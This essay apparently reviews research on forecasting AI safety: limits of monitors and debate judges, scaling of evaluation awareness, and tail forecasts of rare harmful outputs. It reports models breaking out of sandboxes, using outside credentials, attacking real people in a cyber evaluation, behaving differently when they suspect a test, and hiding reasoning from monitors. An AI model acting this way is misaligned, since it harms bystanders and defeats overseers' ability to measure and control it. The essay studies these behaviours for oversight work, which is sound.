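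Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a case where no amount of capability could raise a monitor's accuracy above a fixed limit. The monitor reads a single reply containing a personal detail and decides whether the detail belongs to another customer. Some leaks are obvious, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. In the others, the leaked value looks exactly like a legitimate one, so the reply contains no evidence either way. If a share λ of the leaks is obvious, the best possible balanced accuracy is 50% + λ/2. The available information sets this upper plateau, so only a different test, such as running the request a second time, can raise it.

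Even when every leak was obvious, nine language models averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. More capable models did not consistently score higher. The rank correlation between capability and score was 0.15, although with nine models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A fit of monitor accuracy against capability would have missed the effect of this instruction, which was the most important factor here.

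Elasky and colleagues compared a judge who hears only from the model that proposed an answer with one who also hears from a critic. The table gives the difference between how often the debater and the judge solve the problems on their own, and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when the critic is added. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Difference in solve rate (points) | Effect of the critic (points) |
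|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap but very different results. A better predictor was whether the critic was more accurate than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also had to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. The pairs also cover two kinds of task, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of the task.

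The type of overseer matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Small open models mostly showed no comparable gain, though they too are far weaker than the debaters. Two stronger AI judges both started at about 85%. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

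## Do trends in test awareness and misbehaviour hold from model to model?

If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, even a perfect overseer who sees only the tests learns little about what it does elsewhere, so it would help to know how fast this recognition grows. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, September 2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and that people can use this to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

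### A power law in test awareness

Chaudhary and colleagues did not ask the models whether a prompt looked like a test. They searched for the distinction in the models' activations, in four steps:

1. They took 203 short questions about whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, each with one answer that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use.
2. At every layer (one stage of a model's processing), they averaged the activations for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which serves as the probe.
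3. They gave the model 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. Half resemble tests and half resemble ordinary use. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the probe's direction, averaged over the prompt.
4. They calculated the AUROC at each layer and kept the layer where it was furthest from 0.5.

They plot that distance from 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, because a probe that ranks prompts backwards separates them just as well.

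Choosing the best layer with the same prompts used to measure its AUROC somewhat inflates the AUROC's distance from 0.5. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.03. The best of 20 independent useless probes would be about 0.06 from 0.5, and the best of 80 about 0.08. Larger models have more layers, so this bias alone produces a slight upward trend. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar.

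The number of models is a bigger problem. The paper reports 15 models from four families but names only ten: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two each of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The missing five may be Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers tested but left out of the main analysis.

Three of the ten models, the two smallest Gemmas and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, have most of the influence on a straight-line fit because they account for about four fifths of S, the spread of the logged sizes. The small models are also the hardest to place on a logarithmic axis. If a small model's true distance is 0.05, for example, a standard error of 0.03 is more than half of it.

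The paper draws a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent, R² or interval, so a reader cannot calculate a forecast for a particular model size or estimate the forecast's uncertainty. The height of a point also depends on formatting. GPT-OSS-20B peaked much higher with its standard chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) than with two alternatives.

### The family that did not fit

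Chaudhary and colleagues said they excluded Qwen because its awareness patterns were anomalous and because earlier work had suggested that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. Their appendix shows the excluded results, in which awareness does not rise with model size.

Researchers can reasonably exclude a model for contamination, but not for an anomalous pattern when they are testing whether models follow a trend. Dropping a family partly because it didn't follow the trend makes agreement among the others much weaker evidence that the trend is general. The researchers also kept Gemma 3 27B, which they call an outlier from its own family. Its best layer was the third, and they noted that this resembled Qwen2.5-32B, whose best layer was the second.

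Manek (2026) tested the contamination explanation in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The earlier evidence came from mathematics benchmarks, so Manek ran two checks on the prompts used to measure evaluation awareness.

In the first, each model read the opening 60% of a benchmark question and tried to complete it. A model that had memorised the questions should reproduce the rest. The overlap between the completions and the real text was low for every model, from 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen's score was not unusual.

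The second check compared how well each model predicted the benchmark's text with how well it predicted similar questions. A model should predict text better if it saw that text in training, but every model predicted the benchmark less well. This check is less convincing than the first, because the comparison questions partly overlap with the benchmark and some text is harder to predict whether or not a model has seen it. The two checks make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for Qwen's results, but neither can rule out that a model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

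### More sizes within each family

Manek applied nearly the same probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. The table also shows the relative depth of the best layer, where 1 is the last layer, and how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
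| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

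The Qwen values rise, fall and partly recover. The drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three standard errors, so it is probably real for these prompts. The difference between the two largest models is within the noise. The Gemma 2 values decline throughout, by more than four standard errors in total.

A power law fitted to the six Qwen models' distances from 0.5 has an R² of 0.01. The 95% interval for the change in distance with each tenfold increase in model size runs from a 32% fall to a 40% rise. A modest upward trend is therefore possible, but individual models scatter around the line by about 20%, which would hide such a trend over this range of sizes.

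The three Gemma values fit a line much better on a log-log plot, where their distances from 0.5 shrink with model size along a nearly straight line (R² = 0.97). Extending that line to a model ten times larger, with 270 billion parameters, predicts an AUROC of 0.54, which is close to guessing. Few people would believe that very large models cannot tell tests from ordinary use. With only three points, an R² of 0.97 is also too low to exclude a slope of zero. But someone who had tested only Gemma 2 could have published a high-R² scaling fit with the opposite sign to the one Chaudhary and colleagues reported.

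A fit to all 11 models also slopes downward, by about 31% per decade, with an R² of 0.31. The 95% interval runs from a 54% fall to a 5% rise, and is probably too narrow because it treats models from the same family as independent.

Manek's study is not an exact replication. It used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 instead of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Manek also recorded the highest AUROC across layers, while Chaudhary and colleagues recorded the one furthest from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 could count in their study but not in Manek's. Awareness may still rise with size in the ten models of the original fit, but the claim that it rises across model families in general no longer holds, and a forecast for a new family depends on that claim.

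### What the probe detects

Both studies call their measure evaluation awareness, but the probe's results are only weakly related to the models' answers. Across Manek's 11 models, the correlation between the probe's AUROC and the models' accuracy when asked is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.65 to 0.54. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC but answers at chance level, though only 60% of its answers were usable.

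The best layer to probe also differs between models. In Qwen2.5, it is near the end of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models and near the start of the two largest. A researcher who probed every model at the same relative depth would have found a different trend, which would partly reflect the probe's position. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly and earlier in their processing.

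These fits may partly track a difference in wording between the two halves of the benchmark, which need not have much to do with a model recognising a test. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first one, and Manek reads the activations as they enter a layer. At that point, the activations are the numbers that represent each word-piece, before the model has combined any of them. Averaged over a prompt, they can reflect only which word-pieces the prompt contains, so a probe that reached 0.754 there was separating the prompts by vocabulary.

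### Test awareness in the newest models

The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so researchers cannot plot them on either study's horizontal axis. Researchers have found high test awareness in these models by other methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test.

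Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

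The 29%, 43% and 96% figures measure different things, so the steep curve they would form on a plot doesn't show a trend. AISI and Anthropic used different scenarios, and considering a possibility is much easier than acting on it. Only the four figures from Anthropic's scoring method are comparable with each other, and they differ by at most 11 percentage points. The 96% figure is also so close to 100% that it can barely rise, however much better the next model becomes at spotting tests.

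Changes to the tests can also affect these figures. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, which gives models fewer clues that they are being tested. If an evaluator switches to more realistic scenarios after testing one model and before testing the next, measured awareness could fall even though the newer model is better at recognising tests.

### A misbehaviour rate that fell twelvefold

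Developers can also change a behaviour deliberately. In tests of Anthropic's models in an intentionally weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

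Misbehaviour fell twelvefold between two versions in the same model line, a drop that no curve fitted to earlier models would have predicted. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable version, so a forecaster who expected misbehaviour to grow with capability would also have got the direction wrong.

Training is the most likely cause, since Anthropic had strong reasons to work on this behaviour. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

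AISI's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 seems to point the other way. The researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for previously tested models. This test measures ability, while Anthropic's measures how often a model breaks the limits without being told to. One can rise while the other falls, so a trend in "sandbox escapes" means little unless we know which was measured.

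The 45% success rate also excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. Across all runs, the model succeeded about 16% of the time. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would score nearly the same by that measure. The 45% is the relevant figure for a model that is already trying to escape, and the 16% for one that still sometimes refuses. The newest model AISI tested, codenamed DERWENT, scored 32%, so even the measure of ability has not risen steadily.

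### When a metric changes its meaning

A rate can also fall because the behaviour has become harder to see. Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally penalises what it writes in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discusses openly then falls by 60%, which looks like a large improvement.

But suppose the share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention in its reasoning also rises, from 10% to 35%. Someone reading the reasoning could find at most 90% of the shortcuts before the change and at most 65% after it. This alone would make a count of mentioned shortcuts fall by 28%, even if the model took exactly as many as before. A forecaster plotting the count couldn't tell how much of the decline came from better behaviour.

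Mentions of test awareness can drop without any mistake in training. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models managed this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following an explicit instruction, this result doesn't show how often they omit things in normal use, but it does mean that a count based on written reasoning could become less complete with each generation. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to the same 凤凰网 report.

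Monitoring also depends on models needing to write their reasoning down. To track this, AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models solved problems rated at about six minutes at most, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes.

An increase from six to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings, and it happened between one set of models and the next. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can do with written reasoning has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that pace, 2.7 doublings would take ten months. The six- and 40-minute figures are rough estimates of difficulty, and a single jump could reflect a change in one developer's training as easily as a faster general trend. The jump is a poor basis for a fitted curve, but a monitoring plan that assumed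 slow growth from six minutes would already be out of date.

In May 2026, AISI described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's forecast was qualitative and got the direction right, while the power law for test awareness did not get the direction right in two of the three families Manek studied closely or used for contrast.

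### Models that react to the test

Test awareness matters for misbehaviour forecasts because it can change the measured rate without any change in how a model behaves outside tests. Suppose a model thinks it is in a test in a share q of the runs. It misbehaves at rate t in those runs and at rate n in the others. The evaluator measures

q·t + (1 − q)·n

The table shows the result for two invented models. The first always misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. The second has the same fixed rates, reversed.

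| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Better behaved when suspicious | Worse behaved when suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| 96% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

As test awareness grows, the first model appears to become five times safer and the second almost three times more dangerous. Either model's misbehaviour rate could look quite smooth on a log-log plot, since test awareness may grow smoothly.

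Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and a deliberately weakened sandbox may well look like a trap. Its 3.1% could therefore be low partly because it behaved better when it suspected a test. The size of any such effect is unknown because, as cheema points out, Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

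*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence for the second case. It recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated as part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for this. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things in a test that it would avoid elsewhere.

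That excuse does not cover every attack, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for judging a particular model. But forecasters estimating a rate still don't know whether the bias is upward or downward, so correcting for it can only widen the interval.

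As awareness rises, it gets harder to separate the two rates by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't. If a model considers that it may be in a test in 96% of 400 runs, only 16 runs are left for the unsuspecting group. A true misbehaviour rate of 10% would produce one or two failures in that group. Those 16 runs may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks.

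### Which of these problems affect training loss

Forecasts of training loss share most of these problems in a milder form.

| Source of error | Effect on forecasts of training loss |
|---|---|
| Sparse sampling | Present, but developers can train small models at whatever sizes they need |
| Excluded cases | Present when researchers drop failed or poorly tuned runs |
| Intervention by developers | Present as changes of recipe, which usually push loss down |
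| Changed measurement | Present when the test text changes, but easy to avoid by keeping the text fixed |
| Models reacting to tests | Largely absent |

Sampling only a few model sizes makes safety fits less reliable than loss fits, because safety measures change less smoothly with size. A dip like the one at Qwen2.5 7B would be very surprising in the training loss of a well-tuned model family, so three or four sizes can show a good deal about loss, but they showed little about test awareness.

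Developers try to lower loss at every stage, so their improvements mostly speed up the existing trend, but they try to lower a misbehaviour rate only after noticing it. They may then train against that one behaviour and cut its rate sharply within months. An alarming forecast can therefore prove wrong because people acted on it. Training for some other goal can also bring back a behaviour that nobody is still measuring.

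A model has little opportunity to react to being tested when the measure is plain pretraining loss, because the text is fixed and the model takes no actions whose consequences it could weigh. More models, complete reporting and a fixed test would help with the first four problems in the table, but not with a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. The most capable models suspect tests most often, and they are also the models for which forecasts matter most.

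## Can rare failures in deployment be forecast from small tests?

A failure can be too rare to appear in a test and still happen many times in use. In forecasts of such failures, the horizontal axis is the number of queries one model receives, or the number of attempts at the same task, instead of model size. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

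A system can pass a test with no failures and still fail many times in deployment. If m independent queries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m, because at that rate m queries would all succeed only about 5% of the time. After a million queries without a failure, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten billion queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies measured failure rates by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. It assumes independent queries and fixed conditions, and repeats the calculation for stricter and looser definitions of failure.

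### Fitting the tail of the near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. The chance of a harmful answer is called the query's elicitation probability, p. Queries with p = 0.0001 and p = 0.000000001 would both almost certainly pass a single trial, but the first is 100,000 times as likely to get a harmful answer.

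The method has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries. For one specific harmful output, p follows directly from the model's word probabilities. For a broader behaviour, the researchers sample many answers and count.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About i in m + 1 queries should reach the i-th highest score.
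4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ and a is negative.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Solving the line for p gives

−log p = A·n^(−1/|a|)

where A is a constant. The quantity −log p therefore follows a power law in the number of queries, and p can approach 1 but never pass it. In an invented example, the one-in-100 query has a p of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by two thirds.

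| Number of queries | Forecast p of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. As a sample grows, the distribution of its rescaled maximum can converge to only three types. For one of them, the Gumbel, log S is nearly a straight line far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws for training loss, which is a weak argument.

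The theory also doesn't determine how far into the tail the line becomes straight. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its tail keeps bending. Extending a straight line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values gives a one-in-100,000 value of 4.6 standard deviations, but the true value is 4.3.

The ten highest scores are also a narrow base for extrapolation, because they span only a factor of ten in rarity, from about 10 in m to 1 in m. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, the forecast for a million queries is 6.5%, but it would be 1.7% if the score rose a third more slowly and 16% if it rose a third faster.

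### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for information about it. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecast covered almost three orders of magnitude. They also used 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to measure how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions.

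The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p of a misaligned choice on one question | 0.06 | 0.12 |

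The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, which is a factor of 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Among forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The third row measures a different risk from the first. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

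A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers sampled repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword that indicated useful information. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of 3) for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest p exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the test, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

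The method was weaker in other cases. For averages and similar summaries over ten multiple-choice questions, its mean error in probability was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the baseline. The researchers also used forecasts to choose which of two models would find the riskiest query on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer extrapolations. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but about a third of the misuse forecasts for the riskiest query were too low.

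### A rare kind of query that the test lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times larger than the test set.

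Forecast errors have been traced to three sources. Noise in the highest test scores makes the usual forecast too high on average. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast in either direction. A rare and risky kind of query that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

Suppose a share ε of all queries belongs to that kind. The chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among n deployment queries is

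(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If a kind of query makes up one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will miss it and a deployment of a million will include it. Fitting a different curve to the tail cannot solve this problem, because the test scores contain no information about the missing kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the forecast line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid of traps, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The results are promising, but they trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on kinds of query covered in training.

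Another option is to estimate the rare probability by sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting that probability into a product of larger ones, which are easier to measure. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance might be split into six successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Such methods rely less on the shape of a fitted tail. They also produce many failures during testing, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous when the failures are severe.

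### Where power laws in repeated attempts come from

A related kind of forecast predicts how the success rate changes with k, the number of attempts at each item in a test set. An item might be a mathematics problem or a harmful request, and an attempt at a harmful request "succeeds" if the model complies. Earlier studies found that −log of the average success rate often falls as a power law in k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is surprising and how it happens.

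If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k fail is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

for small p. This is an exponential, which falls faster than any power law. The power law appears only in the average over items. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across items, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C·p^(b−1). For large k, only items with very small p still matter, so the share of items without a success is

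F(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) dp

Substituting u = pk takes k out of the integral:

F(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last integral is the constant Γ(b). When F is small, −log(1 − F) nearly equals F, so the measured quantity follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero.

Their data fit this explanation. On each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged across the harmful requests, the failure rate followed a power law for six of seven chat models. The exception, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the attempt limit. It had no group of requests with success probabilities near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

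The curve for a finite test set must eventually bend for the same reason. Once the easier items have succeeded, only the hardest one matters, and the chance that it still has no success after k attempts falls exponentially with k. If some items are impossible, the curve levels off at their share instead. The table shows the share of items without a success, F, in three invented cases. In the first, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across an unlimited population, so F = 1/(k + 1). The second has 100 items, with success probabilities of 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. The third is the same except that the hardest item is impossible.

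| Attempts per item | Unlimited population | 100 items | 100 items, one impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.95% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.007% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 | 1.0% |

With 100 attempts per item, a researcher could hardly tell these cases apart, because an item with a 0.5% chance of success would fail all 100 attempts 61% of the time, as an impossible item always would. Which column to use depends on the question. Use of the first column is appropriate for new items from the population, and the second covers only these 100 items, so a bend in the curve for the test set does not mean that the population's curve bends there too.

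### Fitting the probabilities instead of the line

Researchers often extrapolate success rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the average success rate against log k, where k is the number of attempts allowed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list four faults in this approach. The rate may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k larger than those measured. The fitted points are also not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. For an item with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the success rate estimated from 100 attempts has a standard error of one percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.

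Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success probabilities across items. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose its two parameters to make the observed success counts most likely. Their forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, so it always stays between 0 and 100%. They also spend more attempts on hard items, since these determine the result at large k. They give each new attempt to the item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts.

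A synthetic test used 256 attempts on 64 items to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts per item. The table compares the forecasting method with the earlier distribution fit from Schaeffer and colleagues, using typical errors converted from mean squared errors.

| Method | Equal attempts per item | More attempts on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| New beta fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Earlier distribution fit | 17 points | 5 points |

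Most of the improvement came from the new fit. But the test favoured that fit because the true success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a special case of the beta distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues also used real data with 10,000 recorded attempts per item, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their forecasts were the closest to the measured rates, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%, which the researchers capped at 100% before scoring.

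The beta fit can still overestimate success when some items are impossible. If half the items have a 30% chance of success per attempt and half have none, the true success rate levels off at 50% with repeated attempts, but a fit based on too few attempts at the impossible half predicts a higher rate. With 10,000 attempts per item, the researchers could not check probabilities much below one in 10,000. Developers may need forecasts for far more attempts than that.

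### Why these lines deserve more trust than fits over model size

The derivation for repeated attempts gives a reason to expect a power law and shows what would break it, so a researcher can look for items with success probabilities near zero and run more attempts on them. The published fit of evaluation awareness against parameter count came with no such reason to expect the trend to continue, and it did not hold in other model families.

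Fits over the number of queries or attempts also keep the model fixed, so changes in the training recipe can't affect the trend. They are easier to check, because a developer can test the same model on ten times as many queries without training a larger one.

The mechanism explains how a certain density near zero produces a power law, but not why that density should exist. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that clean power laws attract more research. Neither explanation would give much reason to expect the same pattern among users' queries.

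Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion also means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as in the longest test by Jones and colleagues. They expect the method to extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot, which seems optimistic for a line fitted to a single tenfold range of rarity.

### When deployment queries differ from test queries

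Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same population, and they did not examine what happens when they don't. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, though users can change later. A model that recognises tests would break the assumption even if the queries were identical, because its measured probabilities would describe its behaviour only in tests.

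Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two populations of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of average difference while their one-in-n queries differ in risk by any amount. Their proof adds a much riskier kind of query at a rate of two in n. Checking that typical deployment queries resemble typical test queries therefore reveals little about the riskiest ones. In their password game, the squared forecast error became 4.5 times larger when test prompts were drawn only from the mildest group and deployment prompts from the others.

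A limit on how much the tail changes is more useful. Suppose that, for any high risk score, queries scoring above it are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test population. A developer can then allow for the shift by forecasting for ρ·n queries instead of n. In the earlier example, with 10,000 deployment queries and a ρ of 100, the forecast for the riskiest query rises from 0.2% to 6.5%. But the developer cannot determine ρ from the test for queries rarer than any it contains.

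A determined adversary may exceed any reasonable ρ, because they search for risky queries instead of sending typical ones and learn from each failed attempt. The formulas for repeated attempts don't cover this, since they assume that every attempt at an item has the same chance of success. The query with a 6.5% chance of a harmful answer would appear about once among a million ordinary queries, but someone who found it could send it 50 times and have a 97% chance of at least one harmful answer, even without further learning.

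Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast from live queries during deployment. This could reveal a gradual change in what users ask, giving a developer time to act before the riskiest queries reached a dangerous level. It would give less warning of a sudden change, such as an adversary discovering a new kind of query.

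## How should such a forecast be made and reported?

Scaling fits fail in fairly few ways, and a forecaster can check for most of them before relying on the curve. The checks work best in the order below.

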